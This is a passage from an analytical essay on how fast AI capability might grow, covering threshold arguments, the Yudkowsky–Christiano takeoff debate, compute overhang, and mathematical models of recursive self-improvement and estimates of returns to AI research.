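Collaboration is also easier in the model than in research. Every member of a group, even one of 100,000, can immediately use everything the others know, and pieces never appear to fit when they don't. In research, people have to check whether a combination works. Gravner and Sivakoff studied a version in which a person needs several acquaintances in a group before joining it. For puzzles where each piece fits a limited number of others, the number of links needed grows roughly as the square of the number of required acquaintances, so doubling that requirement roughly quadruples the links. *Multi-coloured jigsaw percolation on random graphs* (2017) covers groups that need three or more kinds of link to merge. If a research project needed suitable equipment as well as acquaintances and compatible ideas, the threshold would be much higher. With three equally common kinds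 of link, the number each person needs grows roughly as n^(2/3), where n is the number of people, compared with roughly the square root of n for two kinds.

Even past the threshold, the model measures time in rounds, which could be any length. Twenty-eight rounds take four weeks if each is a day of messages between AI systems, or 28 years if each is a year-long joint project. The time needed to reach the threshold also depends on how quickly links form. Going from 99% of the threshold to 100% takes about six weeks at one new acquaintance a month, or 16 months at one a year. AI could shorten both periods if it helped researchers find results that fit together and test the combinations, but the threshold formula does not determine how fast that would happen.

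## One missing part that holds back the whole

A car missing only its fuel pump won't run, and fitting the pump takes it from useless to fully useful in an afternoon. Some people expect machine intelligence to be like this. They think an AI could have almost everything it needs and still be nearly worthless until its developers supplied one missing part.

In jigsaw percolation, a puzzle stays unsolved because links are scarce throughout the network, whereas in the car a single component holds back the rest, which is nearly all in good order. The car's usefulness therefore jumps late, when that component is in place, as the bridge's did with its last span.

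### A large insight, a small part or a threshold

People who make this argument disagree about what is missing. Some think it is a fundamental insight into how intelligence works, often called the "secret sauce". Others think it could be a small part, such as a minor design change, that matters only because the rest of the machine can't work without it. It may also be that nothing in particular is missing, and ability could improve smoothly until it crosses a payoff threshold, beyond which the AI is suddenly worth far more.

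*Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki entry on these distinctions, illustrates the payoff threshold with an example in which an AI of IQ 30 is useless for AI research but one of IQ 35 can automate part of it. The first project to reach 35 might then get far ahead of the others, even though its AI is only slightly better than theirs.

These versions would give very different amounts of warning. If a large insight is missing, money and computing power may achieve little until somebody has the idea, and nobody can predict when that will happen. Any team could find a small missing part at any time. The wiki entry quotes the computer scientist Wei Dai, who argued that John von Neumann's brain must have been built much like a typical professor's, without separate improvements to many modules. Dai guessed that a similar gain in AI might take only a few design tweaks, which a small project could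 find by luck. If developers know where a payoff threshold is, it should be the easiest to foresee, because they can measure ability as it rises.

Yudkowsky has argued for a sudden jump since the 2000s, and his remarks suggest that the missing part could be either a small component or a large insight. He once pointed out that removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by much more than 2%. His example was feral children, who have ordinary human brains but never received the culture that other children absorb. Elsewhere he wrote that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights.

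### When every step has to work

The payoff threshold is the easiest version to quantify. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and a failure at one step doesn't affect the others. An AI that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰.

At 95% per step, the AI completes the task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than five percentage points, while the success rate on the whole task rose about 150-fold.

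This is because the AI makes 100 × (1 − p) errors per attempt on average, and its chance of making none is roughly e raised to minus that number. It almost never completes the task when it averages five errors, but it succeeds more than a third of the time when it averages one. The threshold is therefore an error rate of around one in 100 per step, or one in n for a task of n steps.

The next table shows what happens if the error rate starts at 16% per step and halves every year.

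| Year | Success per step | Success on all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 0.000003% |
| 1 | 92% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 96% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 98% | 13% |
| 4 | 99% | 37% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 61% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 78% |
| 7 | 99.875% | 88% |

A customer who tried the AI on this task once a year would reject it for the first few years and might rely on it by the sixth, even though nothing unusual happened to the error rate. The change is still gradual, because the success rate takes three years to rise from about 2% to 61%. For it to rise that much in a week, the error rate would have to fall eightfold in that week. A payoff threshold makes the curve steeper, but it can't by itself turn slow progress into a sudden takeoff.

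The example also makes the early systems look worse than they are. An AI that is 95% reliable at each step completes a ten-step task 60% of the time, and its developer can sell it for short jobs. The longest task it completes at least half the time has about 13 steps. That length rises to 68 steps at 99% reliability and 692 at 99.9%, roughly doubling whenever the error rate halves. If customers have tasks of every length, they will see steady progress. The jump remains only if most of the value is in tasks of about the same length, or if shorter ones are worth very little.

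Checking can matter as much as reliability. Suppose the 95% AI gets a checker that catches every failed step and allows one more try, with the same 5% chance of failure. Only 0.25% of steps then fail twice, and the chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.6% to 78%. The checker is a small missing part, since it can't carry out any of the steps. But a person could do the same checking before it was automated, so the developer would get much of the benefit early, though only at human speed.

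The most doubtful assumption is that failures are independent. An AI that misunderstands its instructions will fail at many steps in the same attempt, so for a given average reliability, more of its other attempts will be free of errors. This raises the success rate on long tasks above p¹⁰⁰ and usually makes the threshold less sharp.

### The first nuclear pile and the Wright Flyer

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this for several days in an online chat. Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone built an incredibly powerful AI, somebody would build a very powerful one that would already be changing the world. He expected the world economy to double in four years before it ever doubled in one. He still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

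Yudkowsky accepted that slightly worse versions would come first, but he thought they might come only hours earlier and do nothing notable. His example was the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, at the University of Chicago. An hour earlier, the pile had been not quite critical.

The physics is a good illustration of a threshold. In a pile, each neutron leads on average to some number of new neutrons in the next generation. If that number is 1.001, the neutrons multiply about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. If it is 0.999, they dwindle by about the same factor. The two piles are nearly identical, and an engineer comparing their parts would struggle to tell which one was dangerous. (The AI equivalent would be a system that improves itself, which is a separate mechanism from a missing part.)

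Yudkowsky also gave the example of the Wright Flyer, the first successful aeroplane. The Wright brothers built prototypes before it, but none was a plane that flew 80% slower. He added that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He thinks history doesn't support the intuition that 95% of a technology should bring at least 10% of its impact.

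Christiano replied that the Wright Flyer had to get much better before it mattered to travelers, and that flying became an industry along the way. Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher in the conversation, took him to mean that the early deep-learning systems were AI's Wright Flyer, and that AI was now in the long period of investment and improvement that came after the first flight. Christiano found nuclear weapons a harder case. He called them about the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI, but noted that even they had taken years and tens of billions of dollars.

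Yudkowsky and Christiano came closer to the idea of a small missing part when they discussed Yudkowsky's example of an AI that starts working only after somebody tells its developers about batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a neural network in a convenient range during training. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he didn't expect it to happen to the best system in the world, because leading developers have already picked up the easy improvements. His argument is convincing for techniques that somebody already knows about, but less so for an undiscovered one, which all the leading projects could lack at once.

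Cotra probably came closest to identifying the real disagreement. She asked how long a given AI would need to become vastly superhuman if it had to do all the work itself. A weak enough system would never get there. Christiano thought the first AI that could would need a very long time, and that the time needed would then fall steadily as AI improved, perhaps by half each year. If it started at 32 years, it would take five years to fall to one, and people would have plenty of time to notice. Yudkowsky thought a small increase in ability could be enough to go from an AI that would never get there to one that would get there quickly. Both expected an AI that needs two years to come before one that needs two hours, but they disagreed about whether it would come more than two years earlier.

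They also looked for something to bet on and didn't find much. Christiano expected coding assistants to improve in small steps and to speed up programming a great deal before anything drastic happened. Coding assistants have since developed in roughly this way, through many usable versions. This is some evidence for his view of AI products in general, but it isn't strong evidence against Yudkowsky, who had said he wouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Yudkowsky's main claim was about the arrival of general intelligence, and years of useful products could come before that.

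### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is our own species. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. He thinks chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. In his summary on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

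Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, and a better grasp of technology would have done little for that. Simple changes might have made them far better at inventing things, but natural selection would not have favored those changes. AI developers do want their systems to be useful, so he expects them to find such changes early, while the systems are still weak.

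Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight. But this can happen only if the chief executive has been ignoring profit, and few AI companies ignore profit.

I think few people would dispute that evolution and AI companies select for different things, but it is less clear whether the difference is enough. In *continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo divided Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that animals could fairly easily have evolved culture if evolution had been selecting for it, which Ngo thought was 50% likely. The second is that people will avoid similar oversights when they build AI, which he thought was 30% likely. A commenter pointed out that if the claims are independent, the chance that both hold is only 15%. Ngo still moved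 only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, because he doubted that an argument so many levels into the debate was still about the right thing.

Ngo considered three explanations for the late arrival of culture, and one of them resembles the 100-step task. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about ten rounds of copying before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts for about 20. Small improvements in memory or attention could therefore have made culture much more useful, and chimpanzees may have been below the level at which it was worth having. In that case humans crossed a threshold without gaining any special part. Ngo gave this a 40% chance of being the most important explanation, slightly less than the 45% he gave the one that best fits Christiano's reply. A commenter objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to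 copy than others, such as building a house. The number of skills a species could pass on might then grow smoothly, even if each skill became learnable quite abruptly.

AI researchers also overlook things. Ngo points out that the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. He adds that developers today choose the training method but not the details of what it produces, so they may not know which feature of the result matters. They also train on whatever they can measure and hope that other skills follow. If general intelligence is one of those other skills, it could appear as abruptly as it did in evolution. The researcher Rohin Shah disagreed with Ngo on this point because he thought evolution had never selected for intelligence, whereas people will, even if clumsily.

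The difference between humans and chimpanzees is also poor evidence for a small missing part in the literal sense, as Yudkowsky himself has pointed out. A part can be missing only from a machine designed to include it, and evolution doesn't build such machines, because every one of our ancestors had to survive with the brain it had. Engineers can easily build something that is complete except for one component, so a missing part might be more likely in AI than it ever was in evolution.

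Nobody has identified the missing part. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size and number of neurons, which would mean our intelligence came from having more of what chimpanzees already had. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, hadn't become equally clever. Christiano answered that elephants mostly need large brains to run large bodies. AI Impacts suggests that people may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and the ability to share inventions.

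Christiano's reply is somewhat weaker when applied to differences among people, such as that between von Neumann and the average professor, because, as he acknowledged, evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. Overall, the human case shows that a small change in design can have an enormous effect on an ability that nothing was selecting for. It is much weaker evidence about abilities that developers test every week and sell to customers.

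### Does heavy spending smooth the jump?

AI Impacts reviewed 11 arguments for a discontinuity around the arrival of AGI and found none of them convincing, although it regards the question as open. It often objects that the feature that supposedly makes AI jump is common in other technologies, where large jumps are rare. For example, intelligence might depend on one simple idea, but people have invented many simple things, mostly without a large discontinuity. This objection is reasonable when AI shares the feature with technologies like bridges and audio players, but it is weaker if AI really is unusual, as Yudkowsky believes.

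The group's objection to payoff thresholds gives a reason to expect value for money to improve smoothly. Suppose that guns became 100 times more useful once their bullets went faster than 500 metres a second, and that current guns fire them at 100. Manufacturers who could pass 500 could charge about 100 times as much for a gun, so they would be willing to spend up to nearly 100 times as much on making one. If they had to spend that much, the buyer would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and neither side would see a large jump in value for money.

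The same reasoning applies to the 100-step task. A developer that earned $1 million a year from a 95% reliable AI might hope for about $150 million from a 99.9% reliable one. It would be willing to spend tens of millions to reach that reliability sooner, and so would its competitors. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and isn't sure how well the evidence supports it. Its one supporting case is nuclear weapons, which greatly increased explosive power per unit of mass but didn't obviously make a similar leap in cost-effectiveness.

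The most serious problem with the argument is that AI's abilities may still jump suddenly even if developers pay a fair price for them. In the group's example, the speed of the bullets may still jump from 100 metres a second to 500. If a large payoff attracts heavy spending, the technical part of the last stretch should go faster than it otherwise would. People who worry about a sudden takeoff mostly care about what AI will be able to do, so a fair price is little comfort to them.

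The argument also assumes that developers know where the threshold is. Gun makers in the example know that it is 500 metres a second, but nobody knows the equivalent for general intelligence. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to Christiano's view. He thought that important advances often came from areas where few people were investing, and gave the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The AI company DeepMind built it with a fairly small team while other companies were spending billions on other kinds of software. Christiano answered that Go had attracted very little investment before then, whereas AI as a whole would attract trillions, so large gains would be much harder to miss. This is a good answer if the missing part is close to what everyone is already doing, but it doesn't help much if the missing part is a large insight that nobody has thought of.

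Software also differs from guns in that most of the cost of an AI comes before the first copy exists. Competition could then push the price down towards the cost of running it, whereas a gun that costs 100 times as much to make stays expensive. Customers might get a sudden bargain even if the developers had spent most of their profits in advance.

So heavy spending should smooth the value of AI where the threshold is visible and many companies are racing towards it. But it gives little protection against a surprise, and it may make technical progress less smooth.

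AI Impacts argues that when an AI lacks just one skill, a person can generally supply it. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough for every road, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so road safety could jump when such cars arrive. But people can use some of the car's skills before then, as they already do when they steer while a computer navigates. Speed is an exception, because a computer that thinks quickly but can't drive safely can't make a human driver think faster. A person who fills the gap may therefore become the bottleneck.

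The group also doubts that matching human ability is a sharp threshold, because people differ widely in skill and an AI will overtake them at different times on different tasks. It accepts that when an invention starts from nothing, some measures begin at a high value. The Wright Flyer, the first aeroplane, was already 40 feet wide. But the group argues that if such a measure mattered, there would usually be a broader one on which people had already made progress, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

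### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computing power, that people can draw on at once when a missing part arrives. While researchers look for the part, chips get better and cheaper and data accumulates. The longer the search takes, the larger the stock and the bigger the jump when they find it.

How much this matters depends on whether insight and computing power are substitutes or complements, as Ngo points out in *continuing the takeoffs debate*. Suppose an insight substitutes for ten units of computing power. If developers have ten units when it comes, it doubles what they can do, but if they have 100, it adds only a tenth. If computing power is instead useless without the insight, ability jumps from zero to ten in the first case and from zero to 100 in the second. A delay is therefore dangerous only if the two are complements, because the jump then grows with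 the computing power that has built up.

Ngo was very unsure whether ideas and computing power are substitutes or complements in AI. His best guess was that they used to be substitutes, when researchers wrote a lot of specialised knowledge into their programs. He thought they had probably become complements, because the most valuable ideas now tend to be ways of using more computing power.

Training a model also takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, which creates another overhang. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained V3, the base for its reasoning model R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in a little under two months. According to DeepSeek's *open infra index*, each node serving these models produced 14,800 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). A node has eight chips, so the training cluster was equivalent to 256 nodes. Analytics Vidhya's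 *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the average output speed as 20 to 22 tokens a second. At that speed, one node could run about 700 copies at once, and the whole cluster about 180,000.

This estimate is too high, because some of the nodes have to process users' input. In one day the service took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. At DeepSeek's rate of 73,700 input tokens a second per node, processing the input would occupy about 42% of the machines. The rest of the training cluster could run roughly 100,000 copies, each writing several times faster than a person can talk. The developer could also run fewer, faster copies. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, whose benchmarks run to May 2026, describes the same trade-off on that newer chip, where serving more users per chip slows the output for each of them.

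A developer could therefore finish training a model one day and have about 100,000 copies at work the next, without buying any more chips. If it were the first model able to do a researcher's job, this would be like hiring 100,000 researchers overnight. A model that good might need much more computing power per word than R1 does. The developer could then run fewer copies, but probably still a great many.

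The usual reply is that slightly worse systems are already using those resources. DeepSeek's 168 billion tokens a day were equivalent to about 93,000 copies of its existing models generating text nonstop. A better model would have to take over their chips, so the gain would be the difference between the new model and the old one. AI Impacts compares this to a new audio player that can be put on millions of computers at once, when each already has a slightly worse one. The group also argues that if adding chips held in reserve brought outsized gains, developers would already be using as many as they could afford.

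The 100-step task shows how much the gain from a new system depends on the quality of the earlier one. Suppose 100,000 copies each attempt the task once, with 98% reliability per step. About 13,000 succeed. Replacing them with copies that are 99% reliable per step raises the number to about 37,000, nearly three times as many. But if the old copies were only 95% reliable, about 600 would have succeeded, and the same replacement would multiply the successes by about 60. Chip use is the same in every case. AI Impacts concludes that easy copying can amplify a discontinuity but can hardly create one. This seems right, because a large jump still requires a new system that is much better than the one it replaces.

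The reply also depends on people putting the weaker systems to work. Yudkowsky doubted that they would be allowed to do so in much of the economy, and thought a car that could drive itself in 99% of situations had almost no commercial value. Christiano expected regulation to matter less in factories, chip-making and solar power. But he agreed that unused ability could be dangerous. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to let AI speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to how good it was, and then one day changed their minds.

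## Progress that speeds up further progress

An AI that helps design its successor can speed up later progress, because the successor may be better or faster at the next round of design work. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion depends on this feedback loop.

With ordinary exponential growth, a quantity goes from 1% of its goal to 100% in under seven doublings, and the last doubling covers half the distance. In an intelligence explosion, each doubling also takes less time than the one before.

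### How long each doubling takes

The usual equation for the loop is

dA/dt = kA^r.

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is a constant. The growth exponent r determines how much a better AI speeds up the work. When r is 0, the AI's capability doesn't affect the speed of improvement, so progress follows a straight line. When r is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. When r is 2, an AI that is twice as capable improves four times as fast.

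Each doubling requires twice as large an increase as the one before, but progress is 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. At r = 1, all the doublings take the same time. At r = 2, each takes half as long as the one before, and at r = 0.8, each takes 15% longer.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells an example with r = 2 that goes back to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AIs running on those computers do the research. Once the computers are twice as fast, the researchers are too, so the next two years' worth of work takes them only one year. The next two doublings take six months and three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so computing speed would be infinite after four years.

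The table compares this with smaller exponents, and every case starts with a two-year doubling. The last column is for an AI that goes from 1% of some goal to 100%.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Share of time spent on the second half of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.3 years | 7 years | 40 years | 22% |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | 15% |
| 1.2 | 1.7 years | 7 months | 11.6 years | 10% |
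| 2 | 1 year | 1.4 days | 4 years | 1% |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times also add up to a finite total, about 15.5 years. The total is finite for any exponent above 1 and grows without limit at 1 or below.

The finish can still be quick when the exponent r is 1 or lower. At 0.8, the AI covers the second half of the distance in about a fifth of the time, because improvement speeds up whenever r is above zero.

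*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) combines two of these cases. AI capability grows exponentially while people design it. Once AI matches its designers, it takes over the design work, and its growth rate becomes proportional to the square of its capability. Kendiukhov used processor performance, doubling every 18 months, as a crude stand-in for capability and supposed that people were 100 times as capable as AI. AI would then need ten years to catch up and about 2.2 more to reach infinite capability.

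In this model, a tenfold error in the size of the gap moves the date by only five years. The exponent r matters much more, because the time left after the handover is 1/((r − 1)g), where g is the growth rate at the handover, about 0.46 a year. That is 2.2 years at r = 2, 11 years at r = 1.2 and more than 200 years at r = 1.01.

### Why there is a threshold at 1

The percentage growth rate, dA/dt divided by A, equals kA^(r−1). Every doubling of capability therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1).

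The threshold is like the one in a nuclear reactor, where the growth rate corresponds to the number of neutrons and each doubling to a generation. At r = 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.15, so it quadruples over ten doublings. At r = 0.8, the factor is about 0.87, and the growth rate falls to a quarter of its initial value over ten doublings.

The comparison isn't perfect. Below the threshold, a nuclear pile's chain reaction dies out, whereas an AI with an exponent of 0.8 keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate. Above the threshold, a pile's neutrons multiply exponentially because each generation lasts about the same time, while AI's doublings get shorter, so the equation reaches infinity in a finite time.

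It is also hard to tell which side of the threshold r is on when r is close to 1. Over ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, the growth rate rises by 7% if r = 1.01 and falls by 7% if r = 0.99. Only the first path reaches infinity in finite time, but measurements of AI progress are much too rough to tell the two apart.

### Where the exponent comes from

Nobody can observe r directly, so researchers work it out from assumptions about how research produces results. Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

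dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity.

The parameter λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Below 1, some of them duplicate or get in the way of each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.75, for example, twice as many researchers make only 68% more progress.

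The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate the same team can achieve by 29%.

Ideas get harder to find, so growth slows if the number of human researchers stays fixed. Most industries have avoided this slowdown only by hiring more researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that fields from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

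AI could supply that extra effort itself. Let A be the AI's efficiency, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power C, the effective number of researchers is C × A, and doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β),

so r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 if λ is greater than β, which means that the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty.

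With the values above, r is 1.25. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce raises the growth rate by 68%, and the harder problems then reduce that higher rate by 29%, for a net increase of 19%.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Many papers use the letter r for a different quantity, λ/β, which they call the returns to research. If the returns are 2, doubling the total research effort doubles efficiency twice over. The returns and the growth exponent pass 1 at the same point, but otherwise they differ:

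growth exponent = 1 + β × (returns − 1).

In the example, the returns are 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, while the exponent is 1.25. If β were 0.2 and λ were 0.3, the returns would still be 1.5, but the exponent would be only 1.1. An estimate of the returns can therefore show which side of the threshold AI is on without showing how quickly progress would accelerate.

The returns are easier to estimate than the exponent. Efficiency can grow at a steady percentage rate only if the boost from extra researchers exactly offsets the increasing difficulty. In that case, the returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

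In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) collected evidence on efficiency from several areas of computing. For image recognition, they cite OpenAI's finding that by 2017 the best systems could match the results of 2012 with an eighteenth of the computing power. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 15 months. If research effort had doubled every 18 months over the same period, the returns would be 18/15, or 1.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort.

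Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the most relevant kind of efficiency is how efficiently a finished model runs, because that determines how many AI systems a developer can have doing research. The main evidence is the fall in the computing power that open models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Tadepalli combined this with three estimates of training efficiency and found that efficiency had grown by 1.33 doublings a year. Research staff at leading companies had grown by 1.24 doublings a year, so the returns are 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of staff.

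The next table shows Tadepalli's estimate alongside the earlier ones the paper collects. The figure for several areas combined comes from Eth and Davidson. The lower of the two figures for computer vision comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025).

| Area | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
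| Language models, an earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Several areas together | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible limits, and the returns exceeded 1 in 56% of them. The share fell to 49% when Tadepalli also required AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli warns that neither share is the probability of an explosion, because both depend on how wide a range was chosen for each input.

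The most important unknown is how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The published figures that Cunningham and colleagues list for language models range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all software improvements together. If research effort tripled every year, these rates would give returns of about 0.4 and 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth in both efficiency and effort, which gives returns of exactly 1.

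It is also unclear what the efficiency figures measure. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data, or from a few changes that help more as developers use more computing power. If so, a large workforce of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might improve efficiency more slowly than the historical trend suggests. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines the related question of whether a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold these researchers back.

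In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use higher estimates of the returns, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if AI did all the research, the returns stayed at that level and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

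### Is the loop already strong enough?

These estimates mostly concern a future in which AI does all the research. Today AI does only some of it, so a better model raises research effort by less than it would then. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close the present loop is to the threshold.

They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. By their figures, doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, the loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

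Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, and engineers at the company have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the productivity figure is very likely an overestimate. Even if it were accurate, the gain would be about 9% per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only roughly half.

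A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a good deal. At 9% per point, each 1% improvement in efficiency leads to a further improvement of about 0.56%, which leads to another of 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. In this model, AI progress would therefore settle at a bit more than twice the pace that growth in staff and computing power alone could support, rather than keep accelerating.

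However, the loop is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, thought the newest systems were likely approaching the threshold. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the estimates assume, the returns are lower than estimated, because the same progress has taken more work.

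### Improvement comes in rounds

The equation dA/dt = kA^r treats improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to finish designing and training a successor, for example, before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, a term physicists use for chain reactions. He argues that whether growth can reach infinity depends almost entirely on how this time changes.

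Suppose r is 2, k is 1 and capability starts at 1, with time in years. The continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. Suppose instead that the AI improves only once a year, each time adding the square of its current capability. Its capability goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than 3.2 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, since the growth rate rises from 100% in the first year to 4,200% in the fourth. But capability is still finite on every date, because only a finite number of improvements have happened by then, and each adds a finite amount.

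Infinite capability on a definite date would therefore require infinitely many rounds before that date, which is possible only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before it, infinitely many fit into two years. Solomonoff's example reaches infinity for this reason.

It is not enough for the generation time to shrink towards zero. Suppose the second round takes half a year, the third takes a third of a year, the fourth takes a quarter, and so on. The total passes four years at the 31st round and ten years at the 12,367th, and it goes on growing without limit. But if the second round takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth and the fourth a sixteenth, the total never exceeds 1.65 years. (The roboticist Hans Moravec had already found a similar threshold for computers that design faster computers.)

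Under Ord's theorem, capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other.

Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity, because the rounds don't get shorter quickly enough. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, yet capability reaches infinity in finite time.

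The theorem, though, is about whether capability ever reaches infinity, not how fast it grows over the next few years. If capability starts at 1, the loop that never reaches infinity takes it to a 620-digit number in just over two years. The loop that does reach infinity takes it to only about 11 in ten years, and takes about a century to reach infinity. In the first few years, people would have far more reason to worry about the loop without a singularity.

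### Growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite

Under the usual equation, dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on some date. Ord's argument allows for growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, because when improvement comes in rounds, growth can speed up indefinitely without doing so.

A few continuous equations allow this too. Kendiukhov and Ord both discuss one where the speed of improvement is proportional to A × log A. Capability then grows as an exponential of an exponential, which overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite on every date. Ord thinks something like this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew. But unlike growth in rounds, this requires a precise balance, which duplicated work or harder problems could easily upset.

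A rising growth rate is therefore weaker evidence of a coming singularity than it looks. If an AI's capability grew by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months, someone using the usual equation might predict a singularity. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in the first year but would never become infinite.

Estimates of the returns to research have the same problem. They cover only a limited period of past research, but a singularity depends on all the progress still to come. Ord treats returns above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion, because the returns could fall later or the rounds could stop getting shorter.

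### How short can a round get?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations of AI can approach zero. Some ways of improving AI take decades, such as inventing a replacement for the machines that print today's chips. Training a better model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes a system capable, so the gains would probably run out soon if nothing else changed.

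A minimum generation time would prevent an AI's capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose an AI doubles in capability every round, and the first round takes a year, the second six months and the third three months. If the rounds kept halving in length, capability would be infinite at the end of the second year. Chan and colleagues say that training runs for leading models can take three months or more, so suppose instead that no round can be shorter than three months. At the end of the second year, the AI would then be 16 times as capable as it was at the start, and it would keep improving 16-fold every year.

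In this example, growth is faster than exponential while the rounds are getting shorter, and exponential once they reach their minimum length. Ord considers a sequence like this quite plausible. Progress would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI took over, and then continue at a steady but much higher pace until it hit some limit. If each round also brought a larger percentage gain than the last, as in the example with squares, growth would stay faster than exponential even after the rounds stopped getting shorter.

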